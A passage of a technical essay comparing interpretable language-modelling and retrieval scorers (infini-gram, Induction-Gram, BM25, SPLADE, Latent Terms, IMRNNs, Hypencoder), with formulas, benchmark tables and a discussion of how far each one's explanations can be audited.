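Liu and colleagues tested the model on human-written text, with a corpus of 360 billion tokens. It gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a model limited to runs of five tokens. The share was above 75% when the matching suffix had at least 15 tokens.

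The average includes many easy predictions, such as the rest of "hippopotamus" after its first few letters. The model was weaker on facts, especially on the first token of a name. That is a serious weakness for an answer like "Thessaloniki", because the first token usually determines which city is named.

Liu and colleagues also mixed the counts with the predictions of Llama 2 70B. With a larger corpus of 1.8 trillion tokens, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 3.95. But the mixture depends on the network's weights, as kNN-LM does. In preliminary text-generation experiments, the counts sometimes favoured irrelevant tokens and led the mixed model off topic.

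### Matching similar wording

Exact matching can fail because of a typo or an unusual phrase. Induction-Gram, from Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models*, adds a search for similar wording within the prompt itself. (The published version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), calls the model GIM.)

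Induction-Gram first looks for the longest exact match in the corpus and in the earlier part of the prompt. If the longer of the two exceeds a threshold of 8 or 9 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, the model predicts from the exact counts there. The prompt wins ties. If neither match is long enough, the model compares the end of the prompt with each earlier stretch of it, using a small neural network. A stretch whose vector has a cosine similarity of $c$ to the end of the prompt adds

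$$\exp\left(-\frac{1-c}{0.1}\right)$$

to the count for the token that followed it. An identical stretch adds 1, one with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05.

A reader can check the addition but not the similarities, which the network learned by imitating a larger language model. It rates two stretches of text as similar if that model would predict the same words after both. The paper claims that Induction-Gram "maintains complete interpretability during inference", but this is true only when an exact match determines the next token. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the median match was only six tokens long, so the learned similarity probably determines most tokens.

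The table gives the percentage of next tokens that each model predicted correctly. The first two models used a corpus of 383 billion tokens.

| Test text | Infini-gram | Induction-Gram | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM (mostly speech and simple text) | 33.5 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 39.3 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 49.2 | 50.3 | 64.4 |

The learned similarity helped greatly on BabyLM but slightly reduced accuracy on web pages. Even with it, Induction-Gram was 13 to 19 points behind Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the gap to current models is probably larger.

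A counting model needs a corpus that resembles its prompts, and this can matter more than the corpus's size. When Kim and colleagues gave infini-gram only 19 million tokens of BabyLM text, it scored 39.0% on the BabyLM test, better than with the 383 billion tokens of other text.

Inexact matching can follow a readable formula too. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous few. The networks learned something close to a weighted count, in which an earlier context's weight grows exponentially with the number of positions it shares with the current one. If each shared position multiplies the weight by 2.7, a context that matches at three positions counts 2.7 times as much as one that matches at two. Anyone could recalculate these weights, but the formula would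 probably miss much of what Induction-Gram's network detects in ordinary text, where two phrases can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

### Adding up shared words

BM25, which NPM uses as a filter, could also serve as a readable scorer. It scores a document $D$ for a query $Q$ by adding up a contribution from each word $t$ in the query:

$$\mathrm{score}(Q, D) = \sum_{t \in Q} r_t \, \frac{(k_1 + 1)\, f_t}{f_t + k_1 L}$$

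$$r_t = \log\frac{N - c_t + 0.5}{c_t + 0.5}, \qquad L = b\,\ell + (1 - b)$$

The logarithm $r_t$ is larger for rare words, where $N$ is the number of documents and $c_t$ is the number that contain the word. In the first formula, $f_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and each repetition adds less to the score than the one before. $L$ lowers the scores of long documents, where $\ell$ is the document's length divided by the average length. The designer sets the constants $k_1$ and $b$.

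Suppose that 9 of 1,000 passages contain "Demetrios" and 200 contain "located". The logarithms are then 4.65 and 1.38. If $k_1$ is 1.2 and the passages are of average length, a word that occurs once adds exactly its logarithm to the score, and a word that is repeated adds less than 2.2 times its logarithm in total. A passage that contains "Demetrios" once therefore always scores higher than one that contains only "located", because "located" always adds less than 3.05.

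This completely explains the ranking, but the rule misses variant spellings and synonyms. A passage that spells the name "Demetrius" scores nothing for that word, just as a search for "car" misses a document about an "automobile", an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). BM25 also ranks whole passages, so a span-selecting model would need a second readable rule to choose the words within them.

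### Learned words under a readable sum

SPLADE, which Formal and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with differences in wording by learning which words to match. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) describes it as an attempt to combine neural training with the interpretability of word-based vectors. A network reads the text and gives each entry $j$ in its vocabulary a score $m_{ij}$ at each position $i$. SPLADE converts these into one weight per entry, and the match between a query $q$ and a document $d$ is a sum over the entries:

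$$w_j(x) = \max_i \, \log\big(1 + \max(0, m_{ij})\big), \qquad s(q,d) = \sum_j w_j(q)\, w_j(d)$$

Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so only a limited number of entries contribute. Suppose a query gives "Demetrios" a weight of 2 and "Greece" a weight of 1. If the passage about Saint Demetrius has weights of 1.5 and 1 for those terms, it scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. If the Athens passage has weights of 0 and 2, it scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The reader can see that the name made the difference, but not why the network gave the first passage any weight for "Demetrios", a spelling it doesn't contain.

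The labels can also mislead. *The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (Kim, Lee and Won, 2025) trained a version of SPLADE with 100,000 vocabulary entries whose output weights started out random, so the entries had no ordinary meaning at first. After training on search logs, mostly in Korean, it outperformed a standard SPLADE model with 32,000 entries when both had to run within BM25's computing budget. A version that started with meaningful entries did better still. A scorer can thus work well with labels that mean little, so an auditor should test whether an entry labeled "Greece" responds to text about Greece.

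*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps BM25's formula but replaces the words with features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder finds up to 16 of 32,768 possible features in each token, and BM25 treats their combined strengths as word counts. The table compares several scorers on two benchmarks. The BEIR score is an average across 15 search datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIMIT is the test from Weller and colleagues with questions such as "Who likes apples?"

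| Scorer | BEIR | LIMIT (% found in top 20) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 0.419 | 94.9 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.502 | 66.5 |
| Contriever (one vector per text) | 0.415 | 2.7 |
| Contriever with Latent Terms | 0.474 | 51.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 0.547 | 85.7 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT with Latent Terms | 0.500 | 83.2 |

Whether a readable formula helps or hurts retrieval depends on the encoder. It improved Contriever on both benchmarks, made the strongest encoder worse, and hardly changed Nomic's BEIR score (0.521 to 0.526). On LIMIT, plain word matching beat every neural method because the questions and the correct documents use the same words.

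With Latent Terms, though, the reader has to trust the features. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", and roughly a tenth to a narrow idea, such as buying. Most of the rest cover broad topics like archaeology. "Both texts activated the archaeology feature" is a vaguer reason than "both texts contain 'Demetrios'". Features from a BERT model without retrieval training scored only 0.245 on BEIR, so the method depends heavily on the encoder's training.

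A capable language model can make up for some of BM25's weaknesses. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) let GPT-5.5 write queries for BM25 and read the results. The system answered 83.1% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, and outperformed published agents that search with neural encoders. Those agents may have used weaker language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the search method. Each search is readable, but GPT-5.5 still decides what to search for and writes the answer.

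### Reading a correction to the vectors

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *IMRNNs*, leave the encoder as it is and try to make a correction to its vectors readable. One small network uses the query to produce a matrix $\mathbf{W}_q$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}_q$, which adjust every document's vector $\mathbf{d}$:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{W}_q\,\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{b}_q$$

A second network adjusts the query, using an average over all the documents. To interpret the shift $\mathbf{d}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{d}$, the method converts it back into the encoder's original space and lists the tokens whose vectors are closest to it in direction.

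For the query "What currency is used in Mexico?", the correction moved a passage about the peso from second place to first. Its similarity to the query fell from 0.94 to 0.87, while an irrelevant passage about weather reports fell from 0.39 to 0.05. The tokens for the peso passage were "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico". Those for the weather passage were "Raining", "Innate" and "Sky".

Saxena and colleagues write that such keywords "directly cause score changes", but the keywords only show which tokens lie closest to the direction of the shift. "Airport" has no obvious connection with the peso passage, and the researchers acknowledge that some tokens are noise. The larger problem is that the method doesn't explain why the peso passage already had a similarity of 0.94 before the correction. It also doesn't explain why the small network selected this matrix.

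On three general datasets, the correction raised the average ranking score of the encoder e5-large-v2 from 0.70 to 0.74. Its main drawback is that it is slow, because the second network has to process every document. This could make it impractical for collections of more than about 10 million documents. NPM's index has 810 million token vectors.

### Scorers that are harder to read

Other researchers are making the scorer more complex. Hypencoder replaces the dot product with a small neural network, which a larger network generates for each query. This removes the one step that token-pair attribution could expand exactly. Because the scoring function changes with each query, what an auditor learns from one query may also not apply to the next.

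Eichholtz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hypencoder Revisited*, repeated the original experiments. On a standard set of web searches, Hypencoder scored 0.735, compared with 0.712 for a similar encoder with a dot product and 0.491 for BM25. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. BM25 did better on several specialised datasets, including ones for checking scientific claims (0.665 to 0.623) and finding arguments (0.367 to 0.258). (Clavié and colleagues report 0.667 for BM25 on a dataset of the same name as the second of these. With the lower figure, BM25's BEIR average in the table above would be about 0.40.)

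On another web search measure, RetroMAE, an encoder that uses an ordinary dot product, beat Hypencoder by 0.416 to 0.387. Hypencoder was also slower, at 365 milliseconds per query even with its fastest approximate search, compared with 131 for the dot product. Hypencoder's gains seem too small and uneven to justify using a scorer that is harder to audit in a system that has to explain its choices.

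### Exact explanations that tell a reader little

Critics can object that a simple rule doesn't make a model understandable if the rule runs over trillions of words. Liu and colleagues' combined indexes cover 5 trillion tokens and at least 2 quadrillion distinct n-grams, far more than anyone could read. Being able to repeat the calculation doesn't make the model understandable either, since anyone with NPM's weights can repeat its calculation too.

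But a reader can follow one infini-gram prediction without the whole corpus, because the prediction depends only on the places where one suffix occurs, and each of those is ordinary text. For more than half of the tokens in Liu and colleagues' test, every match continued in the same way. In those cases, the full explanation is that this word always follows these words in the corpus, which a search of the index can confirm in a fraction of a second. By contrast, NPM's ranking depends on weights that mean nothing individually.

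The objection is stronger when the matching suffix is short and common. If the model had to predict the city from the 9,000 occurrences of "is located in", it would output "Athens" because 60 of them continue that way and only 20 continue with "Thessaloniki". This explanation would be exact, but the counts would mostly reflect how often people write about Athens. The reader would at least learn that the model had not used the name of the church, which is a good reason to distrust the answer.

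Longer answers are harder to explain. A paragraph of 200 tokens has 200 separate explanations, one for each token given the tokens before it. Together they account for every word, but a reader who wants to know why the paragraph reaches its conclusion still has to work that out from 200 sets of counts.
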